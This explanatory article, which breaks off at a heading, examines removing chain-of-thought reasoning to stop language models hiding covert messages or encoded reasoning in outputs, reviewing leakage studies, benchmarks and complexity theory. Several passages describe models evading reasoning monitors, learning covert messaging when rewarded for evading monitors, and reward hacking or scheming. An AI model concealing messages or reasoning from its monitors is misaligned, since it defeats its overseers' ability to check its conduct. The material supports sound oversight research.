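# Removing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning as a Defence Against Hidden Information in Model Outputs

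## Hidden information in model outputs and the case for removing reasoning

Removing chain-of-thought reasoning is a proposed defence against hidden information in the output of large language models. Hidden information is anything an output conveys to some receiver, or back to the model itself, that an ordinary reader of the text does not notice. Most current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can carry hidden information, so the defence forbids them and accepts only an answer.

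### How a model writes, and where its reasoning goes

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each round, it takes in all the text so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the end. The computation passes through a fixed stack of layers, and none of it appears as words. Only the chosen token goes back in at the bottom of the stack for the next round.

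This is why writing things down helps a model. Suppose a user asks how many eggs fill 17 boxes of 24. The model may write that ten boxes hold 240 and seven hold 168, and then add these partial results to get 408. Intermediate steps like these, written before the final answer, are called a chain of thought. A good model can do a sum this small without them. But according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, standard frontier architectures cannot carry out long sequences of reasoning without a chain of thought. This may be less true of the newest models. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* describes a technique in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that improved the model's performance but also means that it reveals less of its thinking.

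A chain of thought can appear in the ordinary reply, as when a user asks a chatbot to show its working, or in a separate block that the model writes before the reply. A setting that produces such a block is called a reasoning mode. OpenAI writes in its documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking that it uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make its reasoning models "produce a long internal chain of thought before responding to the user". In that training, the models learn to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes, which is partly why the blocks are so long.

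A model can still reason in its reply when its reasoning mode is off. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard of scores on a science test, has separate entries for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with its reasoning mode on and off. The model used about 10,490 tokens per test with the mode on and 1,960 with it off. But Vals AI instructed its models to reason step by step before answering. The "nonthinking" entry therefore describes a model that had no separate reasoning block but was still asked to reason in its reply.

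### Covert messages, encoded reasoning and unfaithful explanations

People use "hidden reasoning" loosely for at least three different things, and the defence does not affect them all in the same way.

A covert message is hidden information meant for another party who knows how to read it. For example, a prisoner writes home about the garden, using a code agreed on beforehand with a brother. The censor finds nothing wrong with the letter, and the brother learns the date of an escape. The prisoner already knew the date and needed the letter only to get it past the censor.

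Encoded reasoning is hidden information that a model writes only for its own use, as working notes that a reader cannot understand. It is like a shopkeeper working out a discount in private shorthand on the back of a receipt. The customer can't read the notes, but the shopkeeper uses them to arrive at the price and might get it wrong without them. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) use the term in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* and credit it to earlier work by Lanham and colleagues.

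Papers define "encoded reasoning" differently, which can make them seem to contradict each other. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) uses the term only for notes that are plainly illegible and undisguised. It uses "steganographic reasoning" for cases where a model works on one topic inside text that seems to be about another. In the wide sense, encoded reasoning covers both, since a reader can't follow the model's reasoning in either case. The difference still matters in practice because only the illegible notes alert a reader that something is hidden.

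An unfaithful explanation misdescribes how the model reached its answer, without hiding a message in the text. For example, a manager might hire a friend's daughter and then write a memo attributing the decision to her excellent qualifications. The memo gives a wrong account of the decision, but it contains no code that would reveal the friendship. A chain of thought can be wrong in the same way. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that chains of thought may not perfectly reflect a model's internal computations, but holds that the two are often meaningfully correlated in current frontier models.

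### What researchers have and have not observed

Schulz and colleagues say that nobody has observed hidden reasoning inside innocent-looking text in a production model (one in real use outside the laboratory). They offer three possible explanations. Current training may put little pressure on models to hide anything in their chain of thought, models may have too little control over what they write there, or hiding reasoning may be hard to learn.

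Their experiments tested the last of these. They tried to bring out the behaviour by giving models instructions and examples, by reinforcement learning, and by supervised fine-tuning on finished examples of it. Models readily learned covert messaging and undisguised encoded reasoning under all three methods. Reasoning hidden in innocent text mostly appeared only after supervised fine-tuning, and where it did appear, it took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as covert messaging. For several combinations of model and task, it never appeared within the training budget. In one exception, the cover task made hiding reasoning unusually convenient, and models learned to do it under every method.

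*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate attempt. Researchers gave the model Qwen3-235B pairs of school-level mathematics questions and rewarded it in ways meant to make its reasoning about one question carry information useful for the other. The model earned the reward without hiding any computation. In one test, removing the first stretch of reasoning lowered accuracy, but replacing it with a single random token fully restored accuracy, which showed that the model needed something in that position but did not depend on its content.

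In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no evidence of reasoning concealed within seemingly unrelated text. It also found that models of this class could evade its reasoning monitors (the people or programs that read chains of thought for signs of misconduct) under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers instructed them to. OpenAI suggested that the risk of evasion may largely be confined to tasks that need less reasoning. As late as 4 December 2026, Shiromani and three co-authors still described steganographic reasoning as something that would undermine monitoring if a model could do it, in their post *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*.

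It is debatable how reassuring this is. Observers would miss successful concealment, so a lack of sightings proves little by itself. The failed attempts to teach the skill are better evidence, though they concern particular models and limited training budgets. One of the three explanations also already looks doubtful. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. They also found that better base models reason better without a chain of thought. They called both measures imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

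Covert messages are the more immediate danger. Schulz and colleagues note that earlier experiments had already produced both covert messages and undisguised encoded reasoning under training pressures that occur in real development, such as rewarding a model for evading a monitor.

### The argument for the defence

The case for removing the chain of thought is short enough to set out in full:

1. Hidden information needs text to sit in.
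2. The chain of thought is most of the text that a model writes.
3. So forbidding the chain of thought removes most of the room for hidden information.

The first premise holds almost by definition for covert messages and encoded reasoning. An outside receiver can read only the output, and a model that keeps working notes must put them where its later tokens can use them. The premise fails for unfaithful explanations, because what they leave out was never in the text. Removing the chain of thought deletes a misleading account of the decision, but the real cause remains inside the model, where no one could read it before either.

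The second premise depends on the task. In Vals AI's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, turning off reasoning mode removed about four fifths of the tokens, even though some reasoning remained in the reply. Reasoning takes up an even larger share of the output on a multiple-choice question, where the answer is a single letter. The share is much smaller when a model drafts a forty-page contract or writes a program, because the answer itself is long. The defence is therefore best suited to tasks with short answers.

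The argument for removing reasoning assumes that longer outputs have more room for hidden information. This seems right in general, because a writer can encode information in any choice between wordings that would serve the reader equally well, and longer text contains more of these choices. But removing the reasoning eliminates only most of the room, and the small amount left can be enough. For example, a short answer could still carry a hidden yes or no.

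The argument also does not account for the evidence a deployer loses by removing the chain of thought along with the place to hide information. Monitors read legible reasoning, and the Frontier Model Forum credits such monitoring with catching reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) and scheming, among other misconduct.

Even if all this is right, three practical questions remain. The first is whether a model stops reasoning when a deployer forbids it, and there is reason to doubt that it does. In the tests reported in *Thinking Inertia* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its open-ended responses with its thinking setting disabled. On the Vals AI leaderboard, a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 6,290 tokens per test in its thinking entry and 6,370 in its nonthinking entry, so the nonthinking setting did not shorten the text.

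One question is how much accuracy a model loses when its reasoning does stop. If long problems need written steps, the loss should be greatest on the hardest work, which is the work people most want to hand over. Another question is how much hidden information the remaining text can carry. A single letter and a paragraph of polite explanation can both be called "just the answer", but the paragraph has much more room for hidden information.

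### GPQA and MATH-500

Measuring the loss of accuracy takes questions with known answers, and two public tests supply much of the evidence.

GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, which are meant to be hard to answer by searching the web. Each has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the field scored only 34%, despite unrestricted web access and spending more than half an hour per question on average. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% after excluding questions they later judged to be flawed.

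The Diamond subset contains 198 of these questions. The test's makers included a question only if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most non-experts did not. Because this rule favours questions experts got right, the 65% human score on the whole test is not a fair baseline for a model's Diamond result, though people often use it as one.

GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the test came out. On 1 September 2026, the highest score listed by Vals AI was 95.45%, or about nine wrong answers, from a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores have so little room to improve.

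MATH-500 is a subset of MATH. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes MATH as 12,500 problems from American mathematics competitions, graded in five levels of difficulty. Some problems from its test portion had ended up in a widely used training set. *When2Think* (2026) recounts that researchers therefore sampled 500 problems uniformly and kept them out of that training set. The sample preserves the original mix of subjects and difficulty. Each problem has a definite final answer that a program can check. The model has to produce the number or expression itself rather than choose from options, so a lucky guess is rare.

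Current models also score close to the maximum on this test. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark*, a leaderboard from another independent tester, ranks GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting first with 99.4%, or three problems wrong. Vals AI's *MATH 500* gave the same model 96.00% in January 2026, with Gemini 3 Pro first at 96.40%. The 3.4-point gap between GPT-5's two scores presumably comes from differences in settings, prompts or marking, so a small "loss" from removing reasoning is weak evidence when the scores with and without reasoning come from different testers. The best models can now solve much harder problems than these competition problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath.

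Near-perfect scores with chain of thought make it easier to measure how much a model loses without it, because the score has plenty of room to fall. However, the two tests can't measure the loss on problems harder than their own. Both have also been public long enough that a model might recall some answers from its training data, which would inflate its score without reasoning.

Guessing also earns different scores on the two benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond it earns about 25%, so a model that dropped from 95% to 60% would lose half of its lead over guessing. On MATH-500, where guessing earns almost nothing, the same drop would lose the model just over a third of its lead.

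## Ways of switching reasoning off, and what models still write

A deployer who wants an answer without reasoning has six main controls. The weakest is an instruction to answer directly, which works only if the model follows it. The provider's off switch and an empty reasoning block both remove the place where the model normally reasons. A length cap cuts the model's text short. A pre-written opening makes the output begin with the answer, and a restricted output format prevents the model from writing anything else. Every control except the restricted format still lets the model write freely somewhere in its output, and models often reason there.

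### Telling whether a reply contains reasoning

Researchers have usually treated a reply as free of reasoning if the thinking setting was off, the reasoning block was missing or the text was short. In *Thinking Inertia*, Dianqiao Lei and four co-authors show that each of these signs can mislead. For example, "240 + 168 = 408" is short but contains a step of working, and a long reply can consist entirely of filler.

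Lei and co-authors therefore examined the text itself. They separated each reply's final answer from the rest of the visible text, and measured the remainder in three ways. The simplest measure is the share of replies that are strictly answer-only, with a readable answer and nothing else of substance. They also scored how closely the extra text relates to the question. A separate model turns the question and the extra text into vectors (long lists of numbers), and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, or zero if there is no extra text.

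Text that only repeats the question can get a high relevance score, so the most useful measure is the share of replies with visible inference. The researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only the question and the extra text, and asked whether the text contained at least one step towards the answer, such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option. Restated questions and bare assertions didn't count.

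Five people then labelled a sample of 600 replies and agreed with GPT-5.5 about visible inference 98.8% of the time on average. Excluding the third of the sample that had no extra text to disagree about, agreement still works out at about 98%.

The tests covered three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 (4B, 32B and 235B, for billions of parameters), DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two benchmarks had yes/no questions (BoolQ and StrategyQA), two had multiple-choice questions (MMLU and MMLU-Pro) and two had open-ended mathematics problems (GSM8K, which is school-level, and MATH). Each model ran with its thinking setting on, with it off, and with it off plus one of these additions:

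- a request to think step by step
- permission for a very short lead-in, but no explanation
- a strict order to answer without any reasoning
- an answer opening already written for the model, which only the Qwen and DeepSeek models received

Gemini's lowest thinking setting is "minimal", so it never ran with thinking fully off.

### An instruction to answer directly

Prompt suppression changes only the model's instructions. It doesn't restrict the output, so the model can still write out a page of working before it answers.

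*Thinking Inertia* combined the off switch with the strict instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." This cut the share of replies with visible inference from 5.2% to 0.1% on yes/no questions and from 45.6% to 5.4% on multiple choice, but only from 99.7% to 62.0% on open-ended problems.

The overall figure of 62.0% does not represent a typical model. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B supplied about 61% of the open-ended replies because they answered the full test sets, while the other models answered samples. Visible inference remained in 97.8% of replies from Qwen3-4B, 56.7% from Qwen3-32B and 98.9% from Qwen3-235B. Given the overall figure, the other three models averaged roughly 18%.

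The strict instruction also lowered open-ended accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average, across the five models that can turn thinking fully off. The loss fell almost entirely on the models that obeyed:

| Model | GSM8K: answer-only replies | GSM8K: change in accuracy | MATH: answer-only replies | MATH: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | +0.1 | 2.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 | 26.8% | −6.2 |
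| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 | 1.2% | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 | 60.9% | −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | −22.7 | 99.8% | −28.5 |

GPT-5.4 followed the instruction almost every time and lost more than 20 points on both tests. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B kept reasoning and lost almost nothing. The 15-point average therefore understates how far scores fall when a model actually complies. If scores on hard mathematics don't seem to fall under an instruction like this, the model most likely ignored it.

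A milder instruction can lower accuracy more than a strict one. Qwen3-32B scored 72.3% on MATH with thinking off and 66.1% under the strict instruction, but only 36.9% when the instruction allowed a short lead-in without explanation. The model did not follow the strict instruction on nearly three quarters of the problems. Under the milder one, it always wrote a lead-in but apparently left out much of the working it needed.

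### The provider's off switch and the empty reasoning block

An off switch is a setting in the provider's interface. With open models, it often works by inserting an empty reasoning block. The software writes the block's opening and closing markers, and the model generates the rest as if it had already finished thinking. *When2Think* defines its no-think format this way. Anyone who runs an open model can insert the empty block without the provider's help. With a closed model, a deployer can't see what the switch does and has to trust that the model isn't still reasoning out of sight.

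Both controls remove only the separate block, so the model can still reason in its reply. In *Thinking Inertia*, most models with thinking off gave only an answer on 80% to 100% of yes/no questions. That share ranged from almost none to 95% across models on multiple-choice questions, and was close to zero for every model on open-ended problems. When asked to think step by step, most models reasoned again, even with thinking still off. On one BoolQ question, Qwen3-235B replied only "no" without that request, and wrote 124 words before the same answer with it.

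Skipping a model's reasoning block can move much of the reasoning into the reply. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports averages for QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, over five benchmarks that include MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. With its reasoning block intact, the model wrote 4,868 tokens of reasoning and a reply of 636 tokens. When the block was skipped, the reply grew to 4,794 tokens, so the total fell by only 13%. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 79.7%. In 60% of cases the model later wrote the closing marker itself, although the software had closed the block before the model began. Qwen3-14B moved less of its reasoning into the reply, which grew from 822 tokens to 2,903, and its accuracy fell much further, from 83.5% to 67.2%.

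Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, found the same behaviour in Qwen3-8B. With its reasoning mode off, the model still averaged about 4,060 tokens on AIME24 (a set of hard competition problems), 958 on MATH-500 and 1,365 on GPQA. With the mode on, the averages were about 11,390, 4,380 and 7,450, so the switch did shorten the replies. But the off-mode replies to MATH-500 still contained 646 uses of words such as "wait" and "hmm", while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a reasoning mode, produced none.

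Turning thinking mode off lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 92.8% to 82.9% on MATH-500, from 59.1% to 47.9% on GPQA and from 63.3% to 24.0% on AIME24. The lower scores, like the nonthinking entries on the Vals AI leaderboard, come from a model that still reasons in its reply.

The problem also occurs when models answer questions about images. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested 25 model configurations on 2,415 such questions and counted replies that leaked reasoning, repeated themselves, contradicted themselves or made a show of reasoning without support. These failures were up to 48.6 percentage points more common with thinking off. The researchers had chosen questions likely to provoke them, so the rates don't predict how often they occur in ordinary use.

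### Reasoning in replies to customers

Giga's *Teaching a language model to stop thinking out loud* (2026) reports figures from its own AI assistants, which handle live conversations with other businesses' customers. Giga keeps reasoning off so that the assistants answer quickly. After it moved some assistants to the model GLM-5.2, reasoning appeared in the replies in about 1% of conversations, compared with about 0.03% under GPT-5.2. One customer who asked to speak to a person first received the model's notes on the transfer policy.

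The 1% rate is far below the 99.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on open-ended problems, probably because most customer-service replies need little reasoning. But the leaks were not random. When Giga replayed one affected turn 40 times, the model leaked in 26 of the replays.

The company first tried to suppress the reasoning through the prompt. Telling the model never to narrate its reasoning made little difference. Scripting the exact reply for one decision, whether to offer a transfer, cut leaks there from 21% to zero, but new leaks kept appearing at unscripted decisions. In simulated conversations, all the prompt changes together cut the leak rate from 2.8% to 0.9%, and no later version got below that.

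There were no leaks in 36 replays of difficult turns with reasoning switched on, compared with 15 leaks in 29 replays with it off. However, reasoning delayed the start of the assistant's answer by one to four seconds, which was too slow. Giga also tried a filter that deletes sentences like those beginning "The user is asking", but it missed subtler cases and couldn't replace what it deleted with a suitable answer.

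Fine-tuning worked better. Giga trained the model on pairs of replies that differed only in whether the leaked reasoning was present. Across 44,986 replayed responses, the company's own detectors, which look for text that reads like reasoning, found 111 leaks from the original model and none from the tuned one. This is good evidence that the replies contained less visible reasoning, but little evidence about hidden information that such detectors would miss.

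### The same questions in three answer formats

Models told not to reason still do so most on open-ended problems, but the open-ended benchmarks are also the ones that consist of mathematics problems. To separate the effect of format from that of subject, *Thinking Inertia* presents questions with numerical answers from MMLU and MMLU-Pro in three formats. One question asks for the area of a rectangle whose length is twice its width and whose diagonal is 5√5. The multiple-choice version offers 2500, 2, 50 and 25, the yes/no version asks whether 50 is correct, and the open-ended version offers no candidate answers.

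Qwen3-32B, with thinking off, gave these results:

| Format | Answer-only replies | Visible inference | Accuracy | Accuracy after adding the strict instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 62.5% | 36.9% | 78.9% | 69.6% |
| Multiple choice | 10.5% | 87.0% | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| Open-ended | 0.0% | 90.1% | 52.6% | 40.4% |

Changing the format alone changed how often the model answered directly. Checking a proposed answer apparently takes less written work than producing one. Accuracy is harder to compare between rows because a guess is most likely to be correct on yes/no questions.

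The last column qualifies the study's conclusion that accuracy on multiple choice stays relatively stable when models reason less. On these calculations, the strict instruction lowered Qwen3-32B's multiple-choice accuracy by about 25 points. Its accuracy on MMLU as a whole fell by only 2.1 points, because many of those questions test factual recall. The subject breakdown is consistent with this: with thinking off, Qwen3-32B gave answer-only output on 95.5% of humanities questions but only 36.4% of science and mathematics questions. "Multiple choice" is therefore too broad a category for deployers, since a quiz on treaty law and a set of physics calculations can share a format but be affected very differently by the same instruction.

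### Why reasoning survives in the off mode

Part of the explanation is that a model with two modes uses the same weights for both, so training on long reasoning can affect how it answers when it is supposed to be brief. Wang and colleagues tested this by training copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 examples each. A copy trained only on direct answers averaged 430 tokens on MATH-500 and never wrote "wait" or its equivalents. A copy trained on a mixture of direct answers and long reasoning averaged 2,971 tokens in no-think mode and used such words more than 64,000 times. Its accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 53.1% for the copy trained only on direct answers.

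The researchers then looked for a training recipe that would keep the modes apart. The best version taught reasoning first, introduced the mixture afterwards and used more data. On MATH-500, it cut the average no-think reply from 1,086 tokens to 586 and left accuracy at about 63%. But in their own results for the science and mathematics part of MMLU, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6% as the replies got shorter, although they describe the recipe as maintaining accuracy. Separating the modes more cleanly can remove the reasoning that made the no-think mode good.

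Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, asked how much of the improvement from training a model in no-think mode comes from this kind of reasoning. They studied Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B on 120 competition problems, using three training methods.

Their method uses the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They averaged the untrained model's activations at one layer, once while it was thinking and once in no-think mode, and subtracted the no-think average from the thinking average. This gave a direction from "not thinking" towards "thinking". Training in no-think mode usually moved the model along this direction, and its replies also came to contain more words typical of reasoning.

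A correlation like that doesn't show what caused the gain, so Liu and Honavar cancelled the shift. They subtracted the acquired movement from the trained model's activations as it wrote, then measured accuracy again:

share of the gain due to renewed reasoning = (trained accuracy − accuracy with the shift cancelled) ÷ (trained accuracy − original accuracy)

Suppose training raises accuracy from 30% to 50%, and cancelling the shift lowers it to 38%. Cancelling the shift has then removed 12 of the 20 points gained, a share of 60%. For the nine trained versions that had both gained accuracy and moved towards thinking, the actual shares ranged from 42% to 79%.

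The same interference along a random direction left accuracy essentially unchanged, which suggests that tampering with activations does not in itself damage a model. Two versions had shifted away from thinking during training and become less accurate, and cancelling that shift improved their accuracy. In the opposite experiment, the researchers pushed the untrained models towards thinking, which reproduced 92% to 110% of the best trained version's gain.

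Liu and Honavar note that a single direction may not capture every form of renewed reasoning, and that they tested only competition mathematics. Still, if a new version of a model scores better with thinking off, it may be reasoning more in its replies. A deployer who relies on the off switch would therefore have to repeat any compliance test after each update.

### Caps on length and forced stops

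A cap on the whole output stops the model after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not it has finished. The model can write anything before then, so a generous cap does nothing to remove reasoning. In *Thinking Inertia*, a limit of 8,192 tokens cut off at most 0.35% of replies from Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 in the tests of the off switch and the strict instruction. A tight cap may cut the model off before it answers, and it still leaves room for a short line of working.

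Other caps apply only to the reasoning block. When the model reaches the limit, the software inserts the closing marker and the model has to start its reply. Koh and colleagues studied such forced stops and methods that insert the marker as soon as the model appears confident in its answer. They used QwQ-32B, Qwen3-14B and two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

After a forced stop, the models sometimes continued reasoning in the reply, wrote a second closing marker and only then gave an answer. Depending on the method, this happened in 23% to 34% of replies from QwQ-32B, 16% to 28% of those from the 14B DeepSeek-trained model, and less than 3% of those from the other two models. It never happened when a model had ended its own reasoning.

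The text before the second marker looked like the reasoning that the stop had cut off. It was longer when the stop had removed more reasoning, and it contained nearly all the uses of "Wait". Under one of the methods, its median length on AIME problems was 4,674 tokens, while the actual answer after it took 463.

In a control especially relevant to the defence, they prevented the 14B model from writing a second closing marker, which eliminated the visible sign of the problem. Replies then grew from an average of 1,252 tokens to 2,189, and accuracy fell from 73.3% to 69.4%, because the model was still reasoning but had no clear way to stop. Gentler changes worked better. Adding a phrase announcing the answer just before the forced marker cut second markers from 16.3% of replies to 0.1% and shortened the replies to 444 tokens, with no loss of accuracy. But this model had already done much of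 its reasoning before the stop, so the result doesn't show that a model can skip reasoning without losing accuracy.

Stopping a model's reasoning can lower accuracy even when the stop is well timed. In *VERS* (2026), researchers let a model reason until four successive checks produced the same answer, then closed the reasoning block and had it write its reply. It scored 49.4%, against 53.2% when it reasoned for a further 2,388 tokens. When they skipped the written reply and took the answer the model had settled on, accuracy fell 13.7 points below the full-reasoning score instead of 3.9. Writing the reply evidently added almost ten points, presumably because the model used some of it to rework the problem.

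### A pre-written answer opening

Software can also write the first few words of the reply. In *Thinking Inertia*, it wrote "The answer is" and opened an answer box, and the model had to continue from inside the box. The model could no longer put its reasoning before its answer, but it could still write anything afterwards.

This control reduced accuracy far more than any other in the study. On the four models that received it, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 74.7% on yes/no questions, from 77.7% to 59.9% on multiple choice and from 83.8% to 32.8% on open-ended problems. The comparison with the off-switch test is imperfect because the samples and some of the model versions differed, but those differences are unlikely to explain a 51-point drop on open-ended problems.

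The scores count only the answer in the first box, but some models reasoned after filling it. Qwen3-4B did so on 98.9% of open-ended problems. Its first answers were right only 18.6% of the time, and it often changed them later. When asked a question about a crab and a king-sized mattress, Qwen3-235B answered "yes", compared their sizes, and then corrected its answer to "no". A deployer who accepts corrected answers regains some accuracy but also brings back the reasoning that the defence was meant to remove.

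On open-ended problems, Qwen3-235B stopped after the box, giving answer-only output, in 94.5% of cases, and it got 40.7% of the problems right. But the box could still contain working. In one reply to a GSM8K problem, the model wrote the whole calculation inside it: 170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160. The researchers' measures of leftover text ignore the contents of the first box, so they miss such working. Nearly a third of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's replies left the box empty, never closed it or contained nothing that the scoring program could read as an answer.

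The opening has to be part of the model's own reply. When the researchers put the same words at the end of the user's message, the model began its own reply and behaved much as it did with the off switch alone. Some providers don't let outsiders start the model's reply. The researchers left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini because they could not confirm that either service allowed it.

### An output format that admits only an answer

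The strongest control sets the probability of any token outside the permitted format to zero before the model picks each token. If the format is a single letter from A to D, the model can write only one of those letters, which leaves no room for written reasoning. This control doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

An output format guarantees that a model writes no reasoning only if it leaves no room for any. Many deployers ask for structured output with named fields, and a model can still write its reasoning in a field called "explanation" or "notes". It can also do so in an answer field that accepts any text, as the calculation inside the box shows. A format can prevent this by requiring a single whole number or a date, but not when the answer is a legal opinion, which itself consists of sentences and arguments.

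A restricted format also doesn't guarantee a good answer, only a well-formed one. It would have turned DeepSeek-V4-Flash's empty and unclosed boxes into valid-looking answers, which isn't obviously an improvement, because the deployer can at least see from a broken reply that something went wrong. The model must also commit to an answer immediately, as it does after a pre-written opening, so similar losses of accuracy are likely on problems that need working out.

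### What a deployer would have to check

Prompt suppression makes reasoning in the visible text less likely, but doesn't guarantee that any particular reply will be free of it. The size of the effect depends on the model, the subject and the answer format. GPT-5.4's near-perfect record covers only one model on those tests, and its next reply could still include reasoning.

A deployer who needs answer-only output therefore has to inspect each reply. When there are few possible answers, a short program can compare the entire output with a list of permitted answers and reject anything that doesn't match exactly. The check has to cover any separately returned reasoning, any text after the answer, and the answer field itself, where a model may have put its working. It should not pass a reply just because the reply is short or has no reasoning block.

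When the answer is a number, the program can require a plain value with no operators or words. Free prose is harder to check because no simple rule separates an answer from an argument for it. A second model could judge each reply, as GPT-5.5 did in *Thinking Inertia*, but it would make some mistakes and would look for visible inference, not concealed messages.

When a reply fails the check for extra text, cutting out that text keeps any covert message in it from reaching its receiver. Cutting does not undo encoded reasoning, because the model has already used that reasoning to produce the answer that remains. To rule out encoded reasoning, the deployer has to discard the whole reply and ask again, or use a restricted format from the start. Even then, the check cannot detect computation that the model does without writing anything.

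## Why hard problems need written steps, and what models compute without them

A model that writes only an answer still does a lot of computation before the answer appears. Whether this is enough to solve a problem depends largely on the problem's serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another, because the model has to fit those steps into a fixed number of layers.

### Following a ball under five cups

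Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. A large model may have 60 or more layers. In every layer, each token's position collects information from earlier positions and then processes it. All positions go through a layer at the same time, so a position in layer 10 can use what earlier positions had computed by layer 9, but not what they will compute in layer 30. If each result depends on the one before it, one pass through the layers can compute only about as many results in sequence as there are layers.

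Writing gets round this limit, because the model can read back what it wrote and build on it with all its layers available again.

A cup game shows the difference. Five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 2, and someone swaps the cups two at a time:

| Positions swapped | Ball before | Ball after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 and 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 and 5 | 5 | 2 |
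| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 |

The third swap moves the ball only because the first one put it in position 4. Anyone who missed the first swap would get every later position wrong and end with the ball in position 5 instead of 1.

A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap only has to do one easy step per token. It reads the last position and the next swap, then writes the new position, and it can continue like this for thousands of swaps. A model that has to answer at once must fit the whole computation into its layers.

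The model can use fewer layers than there are swaps. Two neighbouring swaps combine into one rearrangement of the cups, which the model can work out without knowing where the ball is. It can therefore combine all the neighbouring pairs at once, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Eight swaps take three rounds and 1,024 take ten. Doubling the number of swaps adds only one round, but the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough sequence still needs more layers than the model has.

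*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) gives an exact bound for a related problem, deciding whether a route connects two points in a network. A slightly idealised transformer with *d* layers can solve it for networks of up to 2^((*d*−20)/2) points, which is 1,024 points for 40 layers and about a million for 60. But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may never produce them.

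Recalling a fact is much less demanding. A model asked for the chemical symbol for tungsten has to recognise the question and retrieve one association from its weights. This takes few serial steps, so a ban on written reasoning should have little effect on its accuracy.

### What theorists have proved

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the resources they need grow with the length of the input. The class TC⁰ contains problems, such as adding a long column of numbers, that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve at any input length if the circuits can grow wider. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results tend to place transformers without a chain of thought in this class.

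The cup game probably lies outside TC⁰. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes that tracking rearrangements of five or more objects is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹. Theorists widely believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, and the claim that transformers need written steps for the cup game depends on that conjecture.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a model gains from different amounts of writing:

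| Written steps for an input of *n* tokens | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more |
| About *n* | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can track, including the cups |
| A fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² | With all such powers allowed, exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

For 1,000 swaps, log *n* is about ten, and ten written steps would not be enough in general. Merrill and Sabharwal found no specific reasoning problem for which so few steps would help. Their proofs assume that the model's numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. To show what written steps make possible, they also simplified the attention mechanism and slightly generalised how the model rescales its numbers.

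*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes fixed precision, which is closer to real hardware. Without written steps, a fixed-precision transformer is even weaker. On long enough inputs, it cannot tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. With *T* written steps, it can imitate any logic circuit of *T* gates by computing one gate per token.

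Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch. On rearrangements of five objects, models that answered at once mostly scored around 20%, no better than guessing among five positions. Models that wrote the intermediate arrangements solved the task. Their more informative training data might have explained this, so the researchers trained another group to predict the intermediate arrangements while reading the input, without writing them back into it. This group did much worse than the models that wrote them. Even shallow models in this group did well at moderate lengths on addition with a fixed modulus, a task that suits parallel computation.

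These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length. They explain why a model that answers immediately must eventually fail on some problems as inputs get longer, but they can't be used to predict whether a particular model will fail at 10 swaps or at 10,000.

### Opaque serial depth

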